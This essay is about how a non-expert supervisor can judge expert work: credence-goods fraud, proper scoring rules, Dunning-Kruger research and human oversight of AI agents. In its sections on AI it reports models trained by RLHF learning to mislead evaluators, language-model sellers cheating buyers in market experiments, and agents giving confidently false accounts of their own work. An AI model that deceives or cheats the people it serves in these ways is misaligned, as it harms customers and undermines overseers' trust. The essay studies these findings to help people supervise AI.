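Verifiability helped more when buyers could choose their seller. In that case, it raised the market's share of the possible gains from 13 to 34 per cent, according to 2011 figures reproduced in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). The share reached 46 per cent when buyers could also recognise sellers. Competition without verifiability or recognisable sellers lowered prices, but the undertreatment rate was 73 per cent.

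The experiment probably overstates how well liability works, because its rules prevented sellers from providing an inadequate treatment. Real customers have to prove that the expert was at fault, which is often impossible. Liability can also lead an expert to recommend more than the customer needs. An engineer who has to pay for a collapse, but not for unnecessary steel, has good reason to recommend more steel whenever he is in doubt. The director may accept this, since the extra steel costs less than a collapse, but she should know that he is likely to recommend too much.

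### Fraud outside the laboratory

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers to repair shops for *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*. The average bill was about €70, but it rose by more than 80 per cent when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay, mainly because shops fitted unnecessary parts and charged for too many hours. Shops treated customers worse when they expected the customers to care less about the price. A supervisor spending her employer's money is in much the same position as an insured customer, so she may get a more honest bill if she doesn't mention who is paying.

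In *Health services as credence goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. More than one in four recommended treatment. Dentists who seemed to have spare capacity did so more often, which suggests that money influenced their advice, although some may honestly have disagreed about what the patient needed. The test patient worked like the director's planted tasks. The researchers could identify the unnecessary recommendations only because they already knew that he needed no treatment.

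Customers who are experts themselves seem to be treated differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but they are also harder to talk into an operation they don't need.

### Second opinions and separate diagnosis

A little knowledge may not be enough to protect a customer. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) describes a 2023 field experiment on repairs in which online ratings improved customers' outcomes, but letting customers diagnose the problem themselves did not. But ratings can reflect only what customers notice. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) reports an experimental market in which buyers often changed sellers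 after undertreatment but reacted little, if at all, to overtreatment.

A second opinion can reveal unnecessary work before the customer pays for it. Suppose a garage recommends a £600 repair, and the driver thinks there is one chance in four that a £100 repair would do. If another mechanic can reliably tell her which she needs, consulting him will save her £125 on average before his fee, so it is worth paying him £60.

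Second opinions can also keep the first garage honest, but only if enough customers ask for them. Suppose the garage earns £40 on the small repair, £100 on the large one, and nothing from a customer who catches it lying. If a share s of customers check, a lie earns the garage £100 × (1 − s) on average, so lying pays better than honesty when fewer than 60 per cent of them check. If most garages become honest, customers have less reason to pay for checks, and some garages can start cheating again. Checks also cost money when the first diagnosis was right, and in some of the models that Dulleck and Kerschbamer survey, customers spend too much on them.

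The second mechanic may not be neutral either. If he hopes to win the job by quoting a lower price, he has a reason to recommend a repair that is too small. The driver can avoid this by telling him at the start that he won't get the work.

Some professions separate diagnosis from treatment, as when doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them. In Japan, where doctors often do both, a 2007 study by Toshiaki Iizuka found that their prescriptions responded to the profit on each drug, even after he allowed for patients' health. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) models a case where payment can depend only on the customer's report of how well the treatment worked. If one expert both diagnoses and treats, the best possible outcome may be impossible to achieve when delay is harmful, but with separate experts a suitable contract can always achieve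 it.

Separating diagnosis from treatment can also have drawbacks. Dulleck and colleagues mention a study of heart patients in which combining the two raised the cost of care but, under some conditions, improved patients' health. Someone who does both may learn things during the diagnosis that are hard to pass on. The director could have one engineer assess the floor and another design the steel, but the second should be able to question the first about what he saw.

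### What a conflict of interest shows

The director can take an expert's financial interest into account even when she can't remove it. In the cancer-drug comparison that Goldman cites, company-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions much less often than studies with non-profit sponsors. If bias explains the difference, a favourable conclusion from a company-funded study is weak evidence, but an unfavourable one may be unusually strong evidence.

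Suppose half the drugs are good value, and independent studies reach unfavourable conclusions about 10 per cent of the good drugs and 66 per cent of the bad ones. Suppose also that company-funded studies reach them about 1 per cent of the good drugs and 9 per cent of the bad ones. These rates are invented, but they reproduce the comparison's overall figures of 38 per cent for independent studies and 5 per cent for company-funded ones. If an independent study's conclusion isn't unfavourable, the odds that the drug is good are multiplied by about 2.6 (0.90/0.34). If the study is company-funded, they are multiplied by only about 1.1 (0.99/0.91). An unfavourable conclusion divides the odds by 6.6 if the study is independent and by 9 if it is company-funded.

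An engineer who sells steel is most believable when he says the floor doesn't need any. If he says it does, his financial interest isn't evidence that he is wrong, but he might have said the same about a sound floor. The director should then ask someone with nothing to sell. Asking such a person is much easier than settling a public dispute in which, as Levy observed, each side accuses the other of financial motives.

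### Paying for honest probabilities

If the director will eventually see the outcome, she can pay an expert according to the accuracy of his probabilities, but the obvious method rewards exaggeration. Suppose she pays £10 for each percentage point of probability he gave to the outcome that occurred. If he is 70 per cent confident that a floor will hold and says so, he can expect 0.7 × £700 + 0.3 × £300, or £580. If he claims to be certain, he can expect 0.7 × £1,000, or £700.

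A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which an expert expects to earn most by stating the probability he actually believes. One such rule subtracts a penalty based on the squared error. Count the outcome as 1 if the floor holds and 0 if it fails. If the expert believes the probability is p but states x, he expects a squared error of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

His answer doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when x equals p. If the director pays £1,000 × (1 − squared error), an engineer who is 70 per cent confident can expect £790 for reporting 70 per cent and £700 for claiming certainty.

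Engineers who know more also earn more on average under this rule. If 80 per cent of floors hold, an engineer who knows only that can say "80 per cent" every time and earn £840 on average. Suppose another engineer can identify the four fifths of floors that have a 95 per cent chance of holding, while the rest have a 20 per cent chance. He will earn £930 on average by stating those figures. High pay alone is therefore poor evidence of expertise, just as an ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test. But a difference in pay between two engineers who assess the same floors can be evidence of which one knows more.

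A scoring rule can't be applied without an outcome. If the director cancels the bronze, she can score only the predictions she can still test, such as the engineer's estimate of how far the floor will sag under the sandbags.

A scoring rule also guarantees honesty only if the expert cares solely about his average score. An engineer who believes 95 per cent but says 50 loses about £200 on average, which he may accept if the lower figure wins him a £5,000 steel contract. A cautious engineer may also move towards 50 per cent because that answer pays £750 whatever happens. The director should therefore remove the larger conflicts of interest before she relies on a scoring rule.

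### Training AI systems on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the second rates highly. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this process rewards both.

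*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that, in question-answering and programming, training models on an imperfect stand-in for correctness made them better at convincing human evaluators but no more accurate. The researchers also tried rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward depended on the answer and not the explanation, and evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". A supervisor who relied on her own approval could therefore have missed most of the improvement.

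Those models were from 2024, but the debaters in Wells and colleagues' 2026 experiment showed that AI judges are open to the same problem. Replacing the human evaluator with a model or a set of tests removes some human weaknesses, but training can also exploit any flaws in the replacement.

An engineer can read a new contract and change his behaviour the same day, but a model's behaviour has already been shaped by training, so offering it better terms is no substitute for training it differently. The model's developer can respond to a contract, and can also use a proper scoring rule as the reward in training where outcomes are known. Most supervisors cannot train the model themselves, but they can change an agent's instructions, which can make a large difference.

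### Language models that sell expert services

Erlei ran the credence-goods market as a single round in which people could buy from other people or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024. He told the model to maximise the earnings of the person it was selling for. About 30 per cent of the human sellers chose to cheat at least one of their four buyers. When nothing prevented it, the model always chose the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one.

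Without protection, buyers were more wary of the model than of human sellers, with 66 per cent buying from human sellers and between 44 and 50 per cent from the model, depending on the data it had been given. Groups of four buyers earned 7.4 points on average from human sellers and at most 3.6 from the model. They would have earned 6.4 by staying out of the market. Under liability, about 78 per cent of buyers bought, whether the seller was a person or the model.

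An equal markup can mislead buyers. Erlei gave one version of the model 300 records of people's prices and choices. When buyers could verify the treatment, this version set equal markups and attracted 67 per cent of them, about as many as human sellers did. But it always chose the cheap treatment, although the expensive one would have been just as profitable. In the theory, a seller with nothing to gain from cheating is honest, and the buyers may have assumed this too.

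In Erlei and Meub's later experiment, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, played both buyers and sellers. In single-round markets without protection, the sellers cheated by default and the buyers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most buyers started to trade, but the cheating continued. Sellers given no objective undertreated almost every buyer who needed the expensive treatment. Even when buyers could recognise the sellers, the undertreatment rate was 87 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for human sellers in 2011.

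The AI buyers looked mainly at prices and gave little weight to the incentives those prices created for sellers. In one set of markets, where sellers had instructions to maximise their own earnings and buyers could recognise them, the buyers together earned 55 points over the 16 rounds, compared with the roughly 102 they would have earned by never buying. A director who sends an AI agent to hire an engineer should therefore tell it to compare how each candidate gets paid as well as how much they charge.

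When Erlei and Meub told the sellers, in a single sentence, to care only about fairness between buyer and seller, undertreatment in the unprotected markets fell to between 2 and 5 per cent. Telling them to maximise the two sides' combined earnings had a similar effect, though these sellers set their prices so low that they lost money. The game called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", so a model might behave differently if it were advising a patient about surgery. Still, the results suggest that buyers can't judge a seller's honesty from the name of the model it uses.

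Disclosing an AI agent's instructions can help. When Erlei let human sellers delegate to the model and choose its objective, many told it to maximise combined earnings. Buyers who could see the objective favoured these sellers, and the market became more efficient than one with only human sellers. When buyers couldn't see it, the improvement disappeared. The director can ask a company that sells AI structural reports what it has told its agent to maximise, but the company may not tell her the truth. She should also ask it to accept liability in writing for any floor that fails after its agent has approved it.

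## How well people know the limits of their own judgement

Every method so far depends on the museum director realising that she can't assess the report by herself. Unless she does, she won't ask for a second engineer, a test load or a written guarantee. The best-known research on the subject suggests that people who know little about a domain are bad at noticing when they can't judge something in it, though psychologists still argue about how to explain the results.

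### Unskilled people's estimates of themselves

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed what amounts to a psychological version of the argument in the *Charmides*. They argued that in many domains, people need the same skills to do well as to tell whether anyone has done well. Someone with a poor grasp of grammar, for example, will write bad sentences and miss the mistakes in them.

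Kruger and Dunning tested this on students at Cornell University. In one study, they had 65 students rate how funny 30 jokes were and compared the ratings with those of professional comedians. The quarter of students who did worst ranked at the 12th percentile on average, but put their ability at the 58th. The other studies used tests with definite right answers.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's actual and estimated percentile | Top quarter's actual and estimated percentile |
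|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 and 62 | 86 and 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 and 61 | 89 and 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 and 53 | 90 and 79 |

The students in the bottom quarter overestimated their own marks as well as judging their classmates too harshly. On the logic test, they thought they had answered an average of 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, but their true average was 9.6.

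Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters back to mark five other students' tests, which covered the full range of scores. The bottom quarter's marks were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for the top quarter, and correlated less closely with the true scores (0.37 against 0.66). Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-estimated their rank. The top quarter raised their estimate from the 70th percentile to the 80th, apparently because they had assumed that everybody else knew as much as they did. The bottom quarter had just read better answers than their own, yet their estimate rose only from the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change small enough to be chance. A supervisor may likewise read excellent work without learning that her own judgement is poor.

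The card puzzles asked which cards a person would have to turn over to test a rule. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students a ten-minute lesson in the method, and asked everyone to mark their own answers as right or wrong. Students from the bottom quarter who had taken the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't, and cut their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0. They recognised how badly they had done only after learning how to solve the puzzles. But most people who fail these puzzles make the same mistake, which a short lesson can point out, and ten minutes of structural engineering would help the director much less.

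Kruger and Dunning also limit their claim. A basketball coach can judge a shot he couldn't make himself, because making it takes physical skill as well as knowledge. And people overestimate themselves only if they know enough to come up with an answer, which is why hardly anyone believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs. The director is therefore unlikely to think she can do the engineer's calculation. She is more likely to go wrong on tasks that feel familiar, such as judging whether his argument is coherent.

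### How much of the pattern is statistical

If none of the students had any idea how they had done, and all were slightly optimistic and guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 22.5. Kruger and Dunning found a pattern close to this, but in this example it appears even though no student has more insight than any other.

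In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller attribute low scorers' overestimates of themselves to a general belief that one is better than average, combined with regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people with extreme values on one tend to have less extreme values on the other, so the students with the lowest scores won't generally be those with the lowest opinions of themselves. Luck exaggerates the effect, because a student who has a bad day may land in the bottom quarter and look overconfident even if her estimate would have been right on most days.

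Dunning (2022) replies in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* that the pattern survives attempts to remove these distortions. Feld and colleagues (2017) had economics students estimate their performance in an exam, and used grades from earlier courses to decide who was weak. The pattern shrank somewhat but did not disappear. Dunning also cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 of whom failed the assessment. Before watching a video of themselves, only three of the 36 realised they had failed, and only 17 realised it afterwards.

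In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) accept that weak performers overestimate themselves, but deny that this is evidence of a special lack of insight. Using separate measures of skill reduces regression to the mean but does not eliminate it, because it occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly related.

Both sides cite *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021). In its model, a person estimates her score by combining what she expected beforehand with her sense of which answers were right. If she expected to do well and that sense is unreliable, she will overestimate a low score even though she is reasoning sensibly. In two studies with about 4,000 participants each, the model fitted the data better when weak performers were modelled as worse at telling whether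 each answer was right. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the improvement was slight and could not be seen once the data were grouped into quarters.

In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the explanation more directly. They measured the skill of 151 students and graduates on one set of visual puzzles, then had them solve 90 more and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The familiar pattern appeared again when participants estimated their overall results, with the weaker ones overestimating theirs. But on individual puzzles, the weaker participants were less confident than the stronger ones. Both were about equally unsure of their wrong answers, but the stronger participants were much surer of their right ones. The weaker participants were therefore worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but this didn't explain why they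 overestimated their totals. The differences in performance were enough to account for that.

This evidence counts against the popular version of the effect, in which the least competent people are the most confident. But people's overall ratings of themselves are a poor guide to their skill, and people with little skill can learn less from how sure they feel about a particular answer than skilled people can. If the director is out of her depth, feeling fairly confident about a report is little indication that she has judged it correctly.

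Confidence is most misleading when a person applies a wrong rule consistently. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested for 20 years at 5 per cent compound interest, which grows to about £265. People who think that money grows in a straight line say £200 and are quite sure of it, while those with no theory know that they are guessing. McIntosh and Della Sala agree that genuine overconfidence can arise this way. The director might conclude that her floor will hold the bronze because it has often held 60 visitors, who together weigh about as much. But a weight in the middle of a beam supported at its ends produces twice the maximum bending stress of the same weight spread evenly. She would do better with no theory of floors, because she would then know that she was guessing.

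### Recognising someone better than oneself

Dunning and the psychologist Jeremy Cone extended the argument to judgements of other people. They hold that people spot poor performers more easily than outstanding ones. Dunning calls the general problem the "predicament of the flawed evaluator", in which someone with gaps in her own knowledge has to assess other people's, and may fail to recognise even genius.

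The asymmetry follows if the evaluator marks other people against her own answers. Suppose the director is hiring a conservator for the museum's bronzes and gives each candidate five multiple-choice questions about cleaning metal. She thinks she knows the answers, but she is wrong about the last two.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | True score | Director's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | B | D | A | C | E | | |
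| Director | B | D | A | A | C | 3 | |
| Outstanding candidate | B | D | A | C | E | 5 | 3 |
| Average candidate | B | D | A | A | C | 3 | 5 |
| Weak candidate | B | A | C | D | A | 1 | 1 |

The director counts every disagreement as the candidate's mistake. She marks the weak candidate accurately because she is right whenever they disagree. But she is wrong whenever she disagrees with the outstanding candidate, so she underrates that candidate and hires the average one, who shares her errors.

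The average candidate is an extreme case, since few people make exactly the same mistakes as their employer. If the director is right about 60 per cent of such questions, each question has five options, and the candidates' mistakes are unrelated to hers, a candidate with accuracy c will agree with her on a share

0.6c + 0.4(1 − c)/4 = 0.1 + 0.5c

of the questions. A candidate who is always right will get a mark of 60 per cent on average, and one who is right 20 per cent of the time will get 20 per cent. Over enough questions, the best candidate will still come out on top. But the differences between candidates are half their true size, so she needs roughly four times as many questions to detect them.

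Kim and colleagues found the same bias in AI judges, which underrated models stronger than themselves. The bias should become a bigger problem for human supervisors as AI systems improve, because more of their disagreements with the supervisor will be cases where she is wrong. She can avoid some of it by looking up the disputed answers before marking anyone down. She also needs to check a few of the agreed answers to discover mistakes that she and a candidate share. The problem also disappears for questions where she can recognise a right answer when she sees it, as with a finished sudoku.

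### Misjudging the help of an AI system

Even experts can misjudge how much an AI system is helping them. METR tested this in a randomised trial, published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

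The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 per cent. On those averages, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developer believed it would have taken about 149 without it. The developers knew their projects extremely well, but they had no comparison, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

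METR's follow-up, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), suggests the slowdown may be over. Developers from the original trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took about 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers would no longer take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the remaining tasks were likely to be those where AI helped least.

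Experienced developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. That result has not been overturned, although the trial should not be cited as evidence that AI slows programmers down today. Nobody knows whether developers have become better at judging the effect. Their reluctance to work without AI doesn't show that they have, because the developers in the trial also believed that it was saving them time.

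### When a person adds something to an AI system

A supervisor reviewing an AI system's answers may get worse results than the better of the two would get alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

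In experiments that combined people with AI systems, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, when people alone outperformed the system. When the system alone was better, the combination did worse than the system by 0.54 standard deviations. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The AI systems tested are old, but the second case applies to a supervisor who knows less than her system, and it will apply to more people with newer systems.

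A likely explanation is that someone who is good at a task also knows better when to overrule the system. Suppose an AI system answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the director answers 70 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the system is right on 27 of those. To improve on the system's 90 per cent, she has to be almost four times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right on the questions where they disagree. McIntosh and colleagues' results suggest that people with little skill at a task tend to lack the ability to tell these cases apart.

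The presence of a human reviewer is therefore not in itself evidence that the final decisions are better. She may still have reason to reject some of what the system produces, since an overall accuracy of 90 per cent may include errors that the museum can't tolerate.

### What developers do when they supervise agents

Supervisors of AI agents usually do more than accept or reject an answer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee software agents. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

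The developers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions that the agent must never take, drafted plans with it, and divided large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. A non-expert can do some of this. The director, for example, can forbid an agent to order steel and have it assess one room at a time. But the developers found it hard to tell how much detail an agent needed, because requirements that were obvious to them weren't obvious to it.

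The developers rarely watched the agents at work, perhaps because their tasks were short. One developer complained that about a tenth of an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong but sounded as confident as the rest. The developers did most of their checking at the end and had to repeat it after every correction, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others. Some read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a fault would do little harm.

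Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in these final reviews. Developers assumed the agent had done what the agreed plan described, took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, and skimmed the results for anything odd. They also trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One had delivered a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had read every line and that they "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go.

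In this last shortcut, Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The developer read all the code but still had little idea whether an expert in Go would have accepted it. Another developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two AI models often make the same mistake.

Some of the shortcuts are reasonable. Nobody can read everything a fast agent produces, and good tests may well catch more faults than a tired reader. The study relied on interviews, so it can't show how many errors the developers missed. Still, they had chosen the work, understood programming and knew that agents fail. A director reading a structural report has fewer ways to notice a problem and so has more reason to take the same shortcuts.

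### Keeping score of one's own verdicts

Neither confidence nor experience guarantees that a supervisor's judgement is good, so she needs to measure it. The simplest way is to write down a verdict on each piece of work, and how likely she thinks the verdict is to be correct, before she learns whether the work was right. She needs the written record because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it.

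Suppose the director reads 40 of an agent's reports and records how likely each is to be sound. An engineer then checks all 40 and finds that 32 are. She had given 30 reports a 90 per cent chance, and 25 of those were sound. She had given the other ten a 50 per cent chance, and seven of those were sound. She can score herself with the squared error that could also have set the engineer's pay. Her average is

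(25 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25) / 40 = 0.17.

Lower scores are better, and someone who knew only that the agent is right 80 per cent of the time could have scored 0.16 by giving every report that chance without reading any. The director read the reports and did slightly worse. Her doubts may still be somewhat informative, because 83 per cent of the reports she liked were sound, compared with 70 per cent of those she doubted. But with only 40 reports, that difference could easily be luck.

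The engineer has to check reports that the supervisor approved as well as those that worried her. If he checks only the ones that worried her, she will learn how often her suspicions are justified but not how many errors she missed. She can also test herself with planted tasks, as long as someone else mixes them in without telling her which they are.

The director can find out whether she should overrule an agent by recording her own answer before she sees the agent's, and then her final decision. Suppose that on 50 questions she is right 30 times alone, the agent is right 42 times, and her final decisions are right 38 times. She overruled the agent on ten yes-or-no questions and was right on three of them. The agent was right on the other seven, so she ended up with four fewer correct answers than if she had always accepted its answer. She should overrule it less often, or only on the kinds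 of question where her record is better.

A supervisor can test whether an agent saves her time much as METR did. She lists her next 30 jobs, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to use the agent, and records how long each job takes, including time spent correcting the agent's work. She has to list the jobs before tossing the coin and then follow the result. Otherwise she will leave out the jobs she least wants to do without the agent, as some of METR's developers did, and the comparison will be unfair.

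A score is useful to the director only if it changes what she does. In Powell's interview *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Shows that People Don’t Know What They Don’t Know*, Dunning praises two chemistry professors who gave their students weekly practice quizzes and then made them plan what to do about the gaps the quizzes revealed. The director can make a similar plan without studying engineering. If her record shows that she often approves bad reports about timber floors, she can decide now to send every such report to an engineer, however convincing she finds it.

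## How much of the domain a supervisor needs to learn

The director could also learn some engineering. A degree would take years, but a few months might teach her what a floor calculation contains and where engineers tend to make mistakes. Researchers have rarely measured how much a supervisor's judgement improves as she learns more about the work. They have mostly studied whether bosses who know the work run better organisations or have happier staff, and neither result would show that those bosses can tell good work from bad.

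### Bosses who know the work

Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, asked whether doctors run the best American hospitals. She took the 100 top-ranked hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease) from a 2009 magazine ranking, with some hospitals appearing on more than one list, and looked up whether each chief executive had trained in medicine. Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of those for digestive disorders and 37 of those for heart disease, but only about 4 per cent of all hospitals in the country. On a 100-point quality scale, hospitals run by doctors scored 8 or 9 points higher on average than the others on the same list.

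As Goodall acknowledges, this doesn't establish that doctors make better chief executives. She looked at a single year, so she couldn't see whether hospitals improved after a doctor took over. The best hospitals may also prefer to appoint doctors. Part of the quality score comes from a survey of doctors, who may rate hospitals run by other doctors more highly. Even setting these problems aside, the chief executive's training accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in quality among the cancer hospitals.

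Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, studied more junior bosses using a British survey of about 1,600 people. Workers rated how true it was that their supervisor could do their job if they were away. Those who said "very true" were about 0.4 points more satisfied with their jobs, on a seven-point scale, than those who said "not true at all". The gap was about 0.9 points when the question was whether the supervisor knew his own job well. When Artz and colleagues analysed both answers together, the link between job satisfaction and the supervisor's ability to do the worker's job shrank by more than half, while the link with knowing his own job barely changed. Workers apparently care more about whether a supervisor is good at supervising than whether he could do their job.

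The same workers rated their supervisors' competence and their own satisfaction, so a cheerful worker may have rated both highly. Artz and colleagues partly dealt with this by using American data that followed people for several years. Among workers who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, satisfaction still rose when they rated their supervisor as more competent, though by much less than comparisons between workers suggested. But nobody assigned the supervisors at random, and a new boss may arrive along with other changes that affect satisfaction.

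Bäker, Goodall and colleagues measured expertise more directly in *How clinical expertise drives job satisfaction in Danish hospitals*. They assessed 184 clinical directors by their experience, education and recognition from peers, and surveyed 803 doctors who worked under them. The more expert directors managed their staff better, and their doctors were more satisfied and more inclined to stay. However, the part of each link explained by better management was tiny, with a coefficient of 0.03 for both satisfaction and inclination to stay. This was again a survey, so it can't show that expertise caused these differences. It also didn't test whether the directors would notice a bad doctor.

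*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) comes closer to testing whether chief executives affect how well their hospitals perform. It followed 469 chief executives of English public hospitals between 2000 and 2014, many of whom moved from one hospital to another. If a chief executive is the reason waiting times are unusually short at one hospital, they should also be shorter at her next hospital than its size, patients and history would predict. Janke and colleagues made this comparison for up to 95 chief executives who had spent at least two years at each of two hospitals, using measures that included staffing, waiting times, deaths and finances. They found little consistent evidence that good or bad results followed a chief executive from one hospital to the next. The hospitals nevertheless paid some chief executives persistently more than others, and paid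 those who were doctors more than those without a clinical background.

This doesn't refute Goodall, because only five of the 95 were doctors, too few to reveal an advantage if doctors had one. Chief executives also stayed in a post for only about three years on average, which may be too short to change a hospital with thousands of staff. But the study is a good reason not to assume that an organisation succeeds because of what its leader knows. The leaders in these studies also weren't asked to judge a piece of work, which the director has to do.

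### Reviewers who work in the same area

Scientists who review grant applications judge particular pieces of work, and some know the subject much better than others. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A reviewer who works in the same area as an applicant should be better at telling a good project from a bad one, but may also want that area to get the money.

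Both would change which applications succeed, but in different ways, as these invented chances of funding show.

| Application | Distant reviewer | Close reviewer who only knows more | Close reviewer who is only biased | Close reviewer who is both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Strong | 25% | 35% | 30% | 40% |

Knowledge widens the gap between the chances of weak and strong applications from 10 points to 30, while bias raises the chances of all three applications by 5 points each. So if Li knew how good each application was, she could measure the two effects separately.

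She needed to know this for the rejected applications too. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research even if they don't get the grant. Li therefore matched almost 100,000 applications with articles the same scientists published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted how often other scientists cited those articles.

Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if he had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists attract more citations, so applicants with many close reviewers may be better scientists. Each committee has "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of close permanent members. If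 two applicants each had two close reviewers, for example, but only one applicant's reviewers were permanent members, that applicant had more influential people close to her work without necessarily being a better scientist.

Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, reports that reviewers favoured applicants whose work was close to their own. Each additional permanent member close to an applicant's work raised her chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as if her application had been a quarter of a standard deviation better. But the link between quality and success was also more than 50 per cent stronger for applicants with at least one such member. On balance, the reviewers' knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives Li's estimate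 that the average quality of funded projects would fall by about 3 per cent if the NIH excluded close reviewers.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they also reflect how many people work on a subject. The reviewers were also all scientists, so even the most distant of them knew far more biology than the museum director knows engineering. Li's result shows that a specialist has a modest advantage over a scientist from a neighbouring area, but not how well a layperson would do.

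Li's draft also includes a mathematical model of how a committee should treat a biased expert. If his bias is small, the committee should follow his recommendations, because his knowledge outweighs the harm from the occasional mediocre project he lets through. Once his bias exceeds a certain level, his recommendations are no longer informative enough, and the committee should ignore them. A supervisor who knows less than the committee will find it harder to tell whether an expert's bias exceeds that level.

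### Why specialists can be harsher

In another experiment, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) ran a competition for research proposals on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who rated the proposals' likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. They measured the distance between a reviewer and a proposal by comparing the proposal's standard subject terms with those of the reviewer's publications.

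Boudreau and colleagues found that the reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal rated it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. This is a large difference, because the standard deviation of scores was only 1.7 points after they adjusted for differences between proposals and between reviewers. Using only the closest reviewers' scores would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking.

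Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more in a proposal, mostly problems. For example, anyone can understand the promise of a cure, but only a specialist might notice that the proposed test won't work in patients with kidney disease. They consider the specialists' ranking more meaningful, particularly among the best proposals. This is plausible, but they had no measure of how good the proposals really were, so the specialists may have been finding faults that didn't matter.

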